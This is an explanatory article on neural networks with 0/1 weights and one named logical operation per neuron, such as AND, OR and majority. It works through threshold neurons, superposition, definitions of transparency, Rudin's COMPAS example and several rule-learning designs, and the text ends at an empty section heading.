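# Neural networks with 0/1 weights and one named operation per neuron: what they gain and lose in transparency

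## Why are ordinary neural networks hard to read, and what would a readable one be?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons, each of which takes in several numbers and outputs one. How a neuron treats its inputs depends on numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network gives good answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of attempts to study networks from within, that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

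Anyone who has a trained network's file can look up every weight in it, but this rarely helps a person say why the network turned down one loan application and accepted another. In a small family of designs meant to address this, each neuron computes an operation with an ordinary name, such as AND or majority, and either uses or ignores each input, so the trained network amounts to a formula. A model is readable in the strict sense these designs aim for when a person can restate its whole function as a formula or a set of rules and follow it by hand.

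### What an ordinary neuron computes

An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation. For three inputs:

output = activation(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + bias)

The oldest activation is a step function, which outputs 1 when the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A neuron that uses it is called a threshold neuron. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set threshold, which is the negative of the bias.

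LibreTexts' *Perceptrons*, a textbook chapter by Michael Nielsen, illustrates this with the decision whether to go to a cheese festival. The three yes/no inputs are whether the weather is good (x₁), whether one's partner wants to come (x₂) and whether public transport is near (x₃). Their weights are 6, 2 and 2, and the threshold is 5, which makes the bias −5. With good weather, a willing partner and no transport nearby, the total is 6 + 2 + 0 − 5 = 3, so the output is 1. With bad weather and the other two conditions met, the total is 0 + 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so the output is 0.

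Running through all eight combinations of inputs turns up something the weights do not show. The output always equals x₁. The partner and the transport each carry a weight of 2 and have no effect whatever. If the threshold drops to 3, they matter again, but only together. The chapter stops at these two cases, but the same three weights yield three more rules:

| Threshold | What the neuron with weights 6, 2, 2 computes |
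|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ |
| 3 | x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) |
| 5 | x₁ |
| 7 | x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) |
| 9 | x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ |

The partner's wishes have a weight of 2 in the first, third and last rows, but they are enough on their own in the first, irrelevant in the third and required in the last. The weight's meaning depends on all the other weights and on the bias, and the only general way to find it is to check combinations of inputs. There are eight combinations for three yes/no inputs and more than a billion for thirty. In today's networks, a neuron is typically connected to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

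The inputs usually aren't yes/no facts either. A common modern activation, the ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0, so neurons pass on graded amounts. With a ReLU and its bias kept at −5, the festival neuron turns inputs of 0.5, 1 and 0.2 into 3 + 2 + 0.4 − 5 = 0.4. The next layer then multiplies that 0.4 by a weight and adds it to many other such numbers. Each step is easy arithmetic, but none produces a rule like "the weather, or both of the others".

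### One feature, many neurons

A reader might still understand something of the network if each neuron stood for a feature, the term researchers use for a recognisable property of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues write in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that each neuron in an ideal image classifier would respond to only one feature. Some neurons in real networks come close, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that fired for lipstick and wild boars, and another that fired for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

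The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. The number is +1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. The scheme fails when both are present, because they cancel to 0, as if neither were there. If each feature appears independently in 5% of inputs, both appear together in only one input in 400, so rare features can share a number with few errors.

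The spreading becomes visible with three features and two neurons. Shi and colleagues place the three features at angles of 120 degrees to one another in the plane. For example, the two neurons can take the values (1, 0) for the first feature, (−0.5, 0.87) for the second and (−0.5, −0.87) for the third. The first neuron responds to all three features, but its value is −0.5 for both the second and the third, so telling them apart requires the other neuron. Each feature is still perfectly recoverable from the two values when it occurs alone.

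Training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

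These were toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's unproven hypotheses. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise even when each feature has its own dimension. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features in two dimensions, where a 45-degree rotation makes both features show up in both neurons. In language models, some of the apparent sharing may come from word form. A neuron that fires for river banks and financial banks may be responding to the word "bank", and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that word form accounts for most of the sharing it examined.

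Whatever the cause, a neuron often has no single meaning, which makes the network hard to read. Individual weights are also hard to interpret, because one weight can take part in many different computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) could explain a substantial fraction of the individual weights in sparse networks, where most weights are exactly zero, but not in ordinary dense ones.

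### What "transparent" can mean

The word covers several different properties, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three of them.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction. These can differ, since a decision tree may have thousands of branches even though any single case passes through only ten.

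Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. This rules out models with obscure inputs, even if their arithmetic is simple. Lipton also warns against trusting parts that merely look meaningful. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

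Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee exists for deep networks.

The festival neuron is easy to simulate. It is less decomposable than it looks, because its inputs have plain meanings but its weights of 2 do not. A large network of such neurons is neither easy to simulate nor decomposable. To be readable in the strict sense, a network needs parts that mean something and are few enough for a person to work through. It does not need algorithmic transparency, because a formula can be clear even if nobody understands why training found it.

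Readability also depends on size. Lipton denies that rule-based systems, linear models or decision trees are inherently readable, and says that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same must be true of a network of ten thousand ANDs and ORs.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

One way to deal with an unreadable model is to explain it after training, for instance with a map of the pixels that most affected a prediction or with a simpler model that imitates it. The other is to restrict the model from the start so that it needs no separate explanation.

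Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the person relying on it does not know which cases those are.

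An explanation can closely match a model's answers and still be wrong about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a score that never used race could have produced the same pattern.

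Her alternative is a model with three if-then rules, which a program called CORELS found by searching for the best short list of such rules. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Her model uses age, sex and the number of past offences, while COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, roughly 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

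The comparison bears only indirectly on neural networks, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests a readable model, which the company keeps secret. The case does show that a long, secret score was no more accurate than three rules on a table of data whose columns already had plain meanings. Her wider claim, that readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones, is strongest for data of that kind. Images and raw text are harder cases. She also concedes that readable models take more work, because somebody has to decide what counts as readable in the field at hand, and finding the best small model is computationally hard.

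Lipton is more sympathetic to explaining a model after the fact, because this leaves its accuracy unchanged, and he cautions that anyone who demands transparency should justify whatever predictive power is lost. He also warns that a system tuned to satisfy its audience may produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

Neural networks have usually not been considered interpretable. In *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, Leblanc and Germain (2022) list decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and linear models as the models usually counted as interpretable. They knew of no earlier work that treated a neural network as an interpretable predictor of numerical quantities. They tried to build such networks by using step activations, which act as thresholds, and keeping the networks as small as the task allowed. OpenAI has since trained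 language models to be easier to decompose, and presents this as a complement to analyzing dense networks that have already been trained.

### The vocabulary of logic

Written out, the Rudin model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20; failing that, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; failing that, if there are more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. This is a decision list, an ordered list of rules in which the first that applies gives the answer. Because all three rules here give the same answer, their order makes no difference, and the list reduces to one formula:

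(aged 18–20 AND male) OR (aged 21–23 AND two or three priors) OR (more than three priors)

Each bracket is a clause, which joins conditions with AND. Any condition may be negated, and a single condition also counts as a clause. A formula that joins clauses with OR is in disjunctive normal form (DNF).

The operations themselves work on values of 1 (true) and 0 (false). NOT turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. AND gives 1 when all its inputs are 1, and OR when at least one is. Majority gives 1 when more than half of the inputs are 1. XOR, the "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1; with more inputs, it gives 1 when an odd number of them are. For three inputs:

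| x | y | z | AND | OR | Majority | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any column of such a table can be written as a DNF. Each row where the column has a 1 gets a clause that is true for that row alone, and the clauses are joined with OR. For XOR, the second row gives (NOT x AND NOT y AND z), and the whole column gives four clauses. Majority also has a shorter DNF, (x AND y) OR (x AND z) OR (y AND z), which is true when at least two of the three inputs are 1.

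Ordinary neurons can compute operations like these. The LibreTexts chapter gives the example of a threshold neuron with two weights of −2 and a bias of 3. It outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes NOT (x AND y), and networks of such neurons can compute any logical function. But ordinary training does not guarantee that a neuron will learn an operation with a short name. In the AND and OR neurons of *∂𝔹 nets* (Wright, 2023), the designer fixes the operation, and training determines only which inputs it uses. For example, an AND neuron with five inputs and the weights 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 computes x₁ AND x₃.

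In the readable kind of network, every weight is 0 or 1, so a neuron either uses an input or doesn't. Each neuron applies one fixed operation with an ordinary name, such as AND, OR, NOT, XOR, majority, sum or product, to the inputs it uses.

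## Why do 0/1 weights and one operation per neuron make a function readable?

The neurons in Wright's ∂𝔹 nets are small enough to write out in full, so it is easy to see what each restriction contributes. During training, the weights are real numbers between 0 and 1. A final step called hardening turns each weight into a 0 or a 1 without changing the network's answers, which makes the network a purely Boolean function.

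### What a 0/1 weight does

An AND neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … computes

(w₁ implies x₁) AND (w₂ implies x₂) AND …

"w implies x" is false only when w is 1 and x is 0. If the weight is 0, the bracket is true whatever the input is, so it has no effect on the AND. If the weight is 1, the bracket is true exactly when the input is. This is why the weights 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 in the earlier example meant x₁ AND x₃.

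An OR neuron needs a different bracket, because a true one would settle the answer at once. It computes

(w₁ AND x₁) OR (w₂ AND x₂) OR …

Now a weight of 0 makes the bracket false, and a false bracket makes no difference to an OR.

| w | x | Bracket in an AND neuron | Bracket in an OR neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all the weights are 0, an AND neuron always outputs 1 and an OR neuron always outputs 0.

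The same two truth tables appear in an earlier design, from *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks* (Payani and Fekri, 2019). Payani and Fekri call the weights membership weights and write the AND neuron as a product, with one factor 1 − wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) for each input. A weight of 0 makes the factor 1, so the input has no effect, and a weight of 1 makes the factor xᵢ. Their neurons have no adjustable bias, which matters because changing the bias alone could turn the festival neuron from an OR into an AND.

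Using 1 for "include" is only a convention. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) traces neurons of this kind to a 1993 design by Pedrycz, whose AND neuron used 0 for an included input and 1 for an excluded one.

Negation neurons in ∂𝔹 nets also have weights, but a weight of 0 flips the input instead of removing it. The neuron computes NOT (x XOR w), which equals x when w is 1 and NOT x when w is 0. Wright also gets negated conditions a second way, by feeding the network every input together with its negation. An AND neuron can then include x, NOT x, or neither, but it needs twice as many weights.

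In an AND or OR neuron, a reader can tell whether an input matters from its weight alone, without looking at the other weights or trying out combinations. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, use the standard definition, under which an input is relevant to a function if flipping it changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. In the festival neuron, an input with a weight of 2 could still be irrelevant. In an AND neuron with separate inputs, every input with a weight of 1 is relevant, because flipping it flips the output when the other included inputs are all 1. In an OR neuron, flipping it flips the output when the others are all 0. An input with a weight of 0 is irrelevant in both. Two AND neurons with different weights therefore never compute the same function.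 With five inputs, there are 32 possible sets of weights and 32 different functions.

### From neurons to one formula

Once each neuron is a formula, the whole network becomes one by substitution. Take a network with four inputs, x, y, NOT x and NOT y, two AND neurons and one OR neuron:

- The first AND neuron has the weights 1, 0, 0, 1, so it computes x AND NOT y.
- The other AND neuron has the weights 0, 1, 1, 0, so it computes y AND NOT x.
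- The OR neuron has the weights 1, 1, so it includes both.

Substituting the AND neurons' formulas into the OR neuron's formula gives (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x), which is XOR. In a deeper network, repeating this substitution gives a formula whose only variables are the network's inputs.

Each substitution replaces a neuron with exactly what it computes, so the formula and the network agree on every input. Rudin's objection that explanations added after training must be wrong somewhere therefore doesn't apply here.

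Ghoukasian and Kratsios get the same exactness from the opposite direction, with an algorithm that first infers a formula made of AND, OR and XOR from examples, then builds an ordinary ReLU network to match. An OR takes two ReLU neurons. If s is the number of inputs equal to 1, the pair gives ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is 0 when s is 0 and 1 when s is larger. The first neuron alone counts the inputs that are 1, so a reader needs the accompanying list of which neurons make up which operation. Further training may also stop the network from matching the formula. A network with one named operation per neuron doesn't need a separate list because its wiring already contains that information.

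An exact formula can still be hard to read. Suppose an OR neuron computes x OR y and an AND neuron combines the result with x. Substitution gives x AND (x OR y), which is just x. The input y has a weight of 1 in the OR neuron but doesn't affect the network's output. A reader can therefore see from the weights which inputs matter to a single neuron, but a person or program has to simplify the combined formula to find which inputs matter across layers.

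Simplifying a formula can also make it harder to read if that means converting it to a standard form. Payani and Fekri give the example of (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) AND …, with each input appearing once. A network needs one OR neuron per bracket and a single AND neuron. In disjunctive normal form (DNF), the formula has a clause for every way of picking one input from each bracket, or 2^(n/2) clauses for n inputs. With 40 inputs, that is more than a million clauses, while the original formula fits on a few lines.

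A formula that describes exactly what the network computes can still be wrong, because the network may have learned the wrong rule. In one of Ghoukasian and Kratsios's tests, where at most eight of the 23 inputs mattered, the learned formulas agreed with the real function on only 61% of test inputs on average.

### 0/1 weights with a vote

Suppose we keep the 0/1 weights but let the neuron output 1 whenever at least k of its included inputs are 1. The weights still determine which inputs count, but how those inputs combine now depends on k.

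When k is 1 this is an OR, and when k equals the number of included inputs it is an AND. Between the two, writing the neuron as a DNF takes one clause for each possible group of k inputs. For 50 included inputs:

| Inputs that must be 1 | Clauses needed |
|---|---|
| at least 1 (OR) | 50 |
| at least 2 | 1,225 |
| at least 26 (majority) | about 122 trillion |
| at least 49 | 50 |
| all 50 (AND) | 1 |

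Wright puts the number of clauses for a majority of 50 inputs at over 100 trillion, and no other choice of clauses reduces it. When exactly 26 inputs are 1, some clause must be true, and that clause must mention all 26. If it left one out, it would stay true when that input changed to 0, even though the remaining 25 are not a majority. Every group of 26 inputs therefore needs its own clause.

Majority has an ordinary name and a short, exact description, such as "at least 26 of these 50", and a person can work out its output by counting. But its outputs are harder to explain than those of AND. If an AND neuron outputs 0, a single input that is 0 fully explains it. If a majority of 50 outputs 1, the explanation needs at least 26 inputs, and another case with the same output may depend on a largely different 26.

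Ghoukasian and Kratsios leave majority out of their formulas for a related reason. AND and OR closely match English connectives, whereas majority corresponds to phrases like "most" or "more than half". They cite research in which people checked "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than "all" or "some". "Most" is also an imprecise match for majority, since people often take it to mean well over half.

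Votes are hard to read mainly because of their size, so small ones are much less of a problem. A majority of three needs only three clauses, and it becomes AND if one input is fixed at 0 and OR if that input is fixed at 1. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) train threshold neurons under a condition that keeps the weighted totals well away from zero, which limits how many inputs can be relevant to each neuron. With the limit at three, a neuron can copy one input, combine two with AND or OR, or take a majority of three, with negations where needed. This is guaranteed only if each neuron receives every combination of its relevant inputs during training, which is plausible for three inputs but hopeless for 50.

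### A named AND with graded weights

A network can also adopt only the named operation, such as AND, and let the weights take any value. Perreault and colleagues describe an AND neuron with the inputs "ball", "green" and "heavy" and the weights 0.80, −0.65 and 0.15. In their design, the size of a weight is the probability that the input is a necessary condition, and a minus sign means that the input must be absent. The neuron therefore represents something that is probably a ball, probably not green, and possibly, though unlikely, heavy. They call this difficult to interpret and propose that the weights might be discretised to 1, −1 and 0, so that the neuron means "a ball that is not green".

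Their formula for the output shows how much the two neurons differ. Ignoring its allowance for unobserved conditions, the formula multiplies one factor per input. A positive weight w contributes 1 − w when its input is absent, a negative weight w contributes 1 − |w| when its input is present, and all other factors are 1.

| Ball | Green | Heavy | Weights 0.80, −0.65, 0.15 | Weights 1, −1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
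| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

With a cutoff at 0.5, the graded outputs of this particular neuron would give the same answers as the discrete one. But in a network, the next neuron receives the graded values themselves, so the neuron passes on a light green ball as a 0.30 match, and AND no longer describes what it does.

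Heaviness is harder to interpret because its weight of 0.15 neither fully includes nor fully excludes it. Its absence alone lowers the output by 15%, but the absence of five such inputs would multiply the output by 0.85 five times, bringing it down to 0.44. Whether a weight of 0.15 can overturn an answer depends on how many others like it there are, so the reader again has to compare each weight with all the rest, as with the festival neuron.

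Weights of 1, −1 and 0 amount to 0/1 weights if we add the negation of each input as another input. For example, weights of 1 for "ball", −1 for "green" and 0 for "heavy" become a 1 for "ball" and "not green" and a 0 for "not ball", "green", "heavy" and "not heavy".

### Coats and t-shirts

Wright illustrates readability with a toy problem, predicting whether a person wears a t-shirt or a coat. In the simplest version, the only input is whether the person is outside. The network's two negation weights harden to 0 and 1, so its outputs become "NOT outside" for the t-shirt and "outside" for the coat.

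He then adds four more features: very cold, cold, warm and very warm. The network makes eight copies of each of the five features and gives every copy its own negation weight, for a total of 40 one-bit weights. Four copies of each feature vote on the t-shirt and the other four vote on the coat. An output is 1 if it gets a majority (at least 11) of its 20 votes.

Before simplification the program runs to many lines of nested sums. Afterwards it consists of two sums, each compared with 11. The part of the coat sum that concerns "outside", for instance, is 2 × (outside + NOT outside). Laid out as votes, the two sums are:

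| Feature | T-shirt votes if true | T-shirt votes if false | Coat votes if true | Coat votes if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cold | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cold | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Warm | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Very warm | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Outside | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Wright reads off two rules, among others. A person who is not very cold, not cold and not outside wears a t-shirt. A person who is cold, neither warm nor very warm, and outside wears a coat. Both rules are correct, because the corresponding output is 1 whenever their conditions hold, but both include unnecessary conditions.

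In the t-shirt sum, "not very cold" and "not cold" add 4 votes each. The other three features add at least 1 vote each whatever their values, so the total is at least 11. The t-shirt output is 1 even without "not outside".

In the coat sum, "cold" and "not warm" add 4 votes each, "outside" always adds 2, and the other two features add at least 1 each. The total is at least 12, so "cold and not warm" is enough. Because "outside" adds 2 votes whether it is true or false, it is irrelevant to the coat output by the definition given earlier. Each of the four copies of "outside" in the coat vote has a definite weight, but you have to add them up to see that two cancel the other two. "Not very warm" has the wrong effect, since very warm weather *raises* the coat sum by 2.

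That last oddity deserves a closer look. In each of the four training examples that Wright prints, exactly one temperature feature is true. On that assumption there are only eight possible situations, and the printed sums give the following results:

| Situation | T-shirt sum | Coat sum | Outputs that are 1 | Label, where Wright prints one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cold, inside | 11 | 8 | t-shirt | coat |
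| Very cold, outside | 9 | 8 | neither | |
| Cold, inside | 11 | 14 | both | |
| Cold, outside | 9 | 14 | coat | |
| Warm, inside | 17 | 6 | t-shirt | |
| Warm, outside | 15 | 6 | t-shirt | t-shirt |
| Very warm, inside | 13 | 12 | both | t-shirt |
| Very warm, outside | 11 | 12 | both | coat |

Of the four printed examples, the program clearly gets one right and one wrong. For the two very warm examples, both outputs are 1, although the labels differ. Wright gives no accuracy for this larger network, so it is unclear whether training failed to fit these examples or whether the printed program or table contains a mistake. The labels are also strange, since they assign a coat to somebody outside in very warm weather.

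The example supports the case for readable networks better than its tidy interpretation suggests, because anyone can find the printed program's errors by hand. The program puts people in t-shirts when it is very cold indoors and gives no answer when it is very cold outdoors. An accuracy score would have shown that something was wrong, but not what. For larger programs, Wright points out that one can translate the formula exactly into a problem for a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a logical formula, and use it to check properties that would be too laborious to check by hand.

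But the formula still needed interpretation, and even its designer, reading two lines of arithmetic with five features, added conditions that the arithmetic does not need. He says the majority operation is probably overkill for this problem, and the table of votes shows its effect. In the order of the table, the features change the t-shirt sum by −4, −4, +2, −2 and −2, and the coat sum by −2, +4, −4, +2 and 0. Through repetition and negation, the 40 one-bit weights form two threshold neurons with graded weights, which is the kind of neuron the 0/1 restriction was supposed to replace.

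The rules behind the votes are short. If exactly one temperature feature is true, they are:

- T-shirt: warm OR very warm OR NOT outside
- Coat: cold OR very warm

If the temperature features can occur in any combination, the t-shirt output takes seven clauses. The coat output takes three: (cold AND NOT warm) OR (cold AND very warm AND NOT very cold) OR (very warm AND NOT warm AND NOT very cold).

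An OR neuron could have stored the short coat rule directly, with weights of 1 for "cold" and "very warm" and 0 for the other three features. A reader would then have noticed, without adding up any votes, that the rule calls for a coat in very warm weather.

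## Which operations are the neurons given, and how do the main designs differ?

The designer of a readable network decides which operations its neurons may perform and which choices to leave to training. In Wright's AND and OR neurons, training chooses only the inputs. In other designs, training chooses only the operation, or both the operation and the inputs. Some of these designs include neurons that multiply or copy rather than compute logic. Many designs also have a part, usually the last layer, that counts votes or uses ordinary weights.

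| Design | What training chooses | What a neuron or other part computes | What the named operations don't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of ANDs and ORs | Which inputs to include, sometimes AND or OR | AND or OR of any number of inputs | Often, real-valued weights in the last layer |
| Tsetlin machine | Which conditions each clause includes | AND | A tally of clauses for and against |
| Logic-gate network | One of 16 operations, sometimes the wiring too | A function of two bits | A tally of votes for each class |
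| Arithmetic units | Which numbers to include | Sum or product | Any real-valued coefficients |
| Equation learner | Real-valued weights | Sine, cosine, product and others | The weighted sums between the operations |
| Transformer Program | Which variables to read and how to match them | Copying, counting or looking up | Real-valued weights in the last layer |
| Discrete Transformer | Which variables to read, and small networks to process them | Copying, or an unnamed function of two numbers | The small networks, until someone fits formulas to them |

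### Layers of ANDs and ORs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, introduced a model called Concept Rule Sets, which alternates layers of AND neurons with layers of OR neurons. The 0/1 weights work as they do in Wright's neurons, so each AND neuron in the first layer is a clause, and the OR neurons above it join clauses into DNFs. A model can stack several such pairs of layers. The example in the paper has four inputs, here called a, b, c and d:

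| Layer | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 (AND) | r₁ = a AND c; r₂ = b AND d; r₃ = a AND c AND d |
| 2 (OR) | s₁ = r₁ OR r₃; s₂ = r₂; s₃ = r₂ OR r₃ |
| 3 (AND) | t₁ = s₁ AND s₃; t₂ = s₂ AND s₃ |
| 4 (OR) | class 1 = t₂; class 2 = t₁ OR t₂ |

Substitution and simplification give:

- Class 1: b AND d
- Class 2: (b AND d) OR (a AND c AND d)

Ten neurons reduce to two short formulas, but the model's answer also depends on a tie-breaking rule. When both outputs are 1, the model picks the first class, so it picks class 2 only if a, c and d are true and b is false. No neuron contains that "NOT b", so the reader needs to know the rule as well as the formulas.

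Concept Rule Sets accept only yes/no inputs. A separate algorithm cuts numerical features, such as age, into ranges before training, and the rules can refer only to those ranges. Wang and colleagues later developed the model into the Rule-based Representation Learner, which, according to Perreault and colleagues, also learns the bounds of the ranges. Its linear last layer multiplies each rule's output by a real-valued weight and adds up the results. A person can still read the rules one at a time, but the answer also depends on the weights.

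Perreault and colleagues illustrate the difference with tic-tac-toe, where the task is to tell whether × has won a finished game. A person would write eight clauses, one for each winning line, with three conditions each. Their own network, which has only AND and OR neurons, recovered these rules exactly. The Rule-based Representation Learner spread them over many hidden neurons and combined them in its linear layer. This is only one game, and Perreault and colleagues chose it themselves. But Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, also doubt that the Rule-based Representation Learner is readable, because its accurate model of a standard income dataset involved millions of terms.

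Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*, let training decide whether each neuron is an AND or an OR. Another one-bit setting on each input connection can negate the input. The network writes true as +1 and false as −1, and a connection weight of −1 means "not connected", whereas in the networks of Perreault and colleagues it means "must be absent". Their example decides on loans using two rules:

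- Rule A: (credit score below 600 AND income below $30,000) OR debt ratio above 0.5
- Rule B: (credit score at least 700 OR income at least $60,000) AND debt ratio at most 0.5

The last layer computes an approval score of 0.3A + 0.7B and a rejection score of 0.8A + 0.2B, and the higher score wins. For an applicant with a credit score of 720, an income of $65,000 and a debt ratio of 0.22, A is −1 and B is +1. The scores are 0.4 and −0.6, so the network approves the loan.

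For an applicant with a credit score of 650, an income of $45,000 and a debt ratio of 0.3, both rules are false and both scores are −1.0, so the two rules don't determine the decision. The weights are also a little odd, since rule A describes bad risks but adds 0.3 to the approval score when it is true. A reader can check every case when there are two rules, but with fifty, the last layer is as hard to read as any other weighted sum.

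Perreault and colleagues avoid this sum but still use some real numbers. Each rule has a bias, which estimates how often the rule is right when its conditions hold. A rule with a bias of 0.9 then outputs 0.9. If another rule for the same class has a bias of 0.8 and its conditions also hold, the OR neuron outputs 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. The 0.9 is easy to understand, but calculating the 0.98 requires assuming that the two rules fail independently, which Perreault and colleagues concede is false in most practical cases.

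Numerical conditions in this design are also gradual. The value of a condition like "heavier than 10" rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the cut-off, and training sets both the cut-off and the steepness. To keep the number of rules down, each rule has its own small groups of conditions. This allows "red or blue" to be a single condition instead of two rules, and likewise "below 0.1 or between 10 and 15".

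### Automata that build clauses

*The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) introduced a model of the same name that also learns clauses but has no real-valued weights to round off at the end. Each clause has one Tsetlin automaton for each input and another for its negation. These automata are simple devices that move between a limited number of states in response to rewards and penalties. An automaton's state determines whether the clause includes its input or negation, so it acts as a 0/1 weight in an AND neuron.

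Half the clauses vote for a class and half vote against it. To learn XOR, for example, a machine could use these four:

- For: x AND NOT y
- For: y AND NOT x
- Against: x AND y
- Against: NOT x AND NOT y

Exactly one clause is true for any input, so counting the votes is trivial. In a machine with hundreds of clauses, many can be true at once. Each clause is still an exact AND, but the reader has to count the votes to get from the clauses to the answer.

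### Networks of two-input gates

Petersen, Borgelt and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, fix the wiring and use training to choose the operations. Before training, they connect each neuron to two randomly chosen outputs of the previous layer, and these connections never change. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a function can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions to choose from. Ten of these depend on both inputs: AND, OR, XOR, their negations, and four functions such as "A AND NOT B". Another four copy or negate a single input, and the last two are the constants 0 and 1.

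These logic-gate networks have no weights, so training can drop a connection only by choosing a function that ignores it. Petersen and colleagues used between four and eight layers. Because each neuron has two inputs, an output depends on at most 16 of the network's inputs after four layers and 256 after eight.

To choose between ten classes, a network might have 1,000 outputs, 100 for each class, and pick the class with the most 1s. Every output is an exact formula, but the prediction comes from comparing ten sums, each adding up the results of 100 formulas. Petersen and colleagues wanted speed rather than readability, and their networks can classify more than a million small images per second on a single processor core. They also tried giving the neurons fewer operations to choose from, but the full set of 16 performed better in every setting.

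Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, adapted the design for readability. In their version, training also determines the two inputs of each neuron and the cut-offs that turn numerical features into bits. The last layer still counts votes, but learned 0/1 weights set which formulas count towards each class.

Lampert (2026), in *Weightless Networks for Verification and Control*, works through a network with six inputs and 12 gates in three layers. Substitution gives these four outputs:

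- y₁ = (NOT (x₁ AND x₂) XOR x₃) AND NOT (x₃ AND (NOT x₅ OR x₆))
- y₂ = NOT x₃ OR x₄ OR x₅
- y₃ = 0
- y₄ = NOT x₄ AND NOT x₅

The formulas for y₂ and y₄ are easy to follow, although simplification has removed x₃ from y₄ even though it feeds into one of the gates behind it. The formula for y₁ is exact, but even with only three layers of two-input gates, it is hard to understand without splitting it into cases by x₃. If x₃ is 0, y₁ is 1 unless x₁ and x₂ are both 1. If x₃ is 1, y₁ is 1 only when x₁, x₂ and x₅ are 1 and x₆ is 0.

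### Neurons that are discrete but have no name

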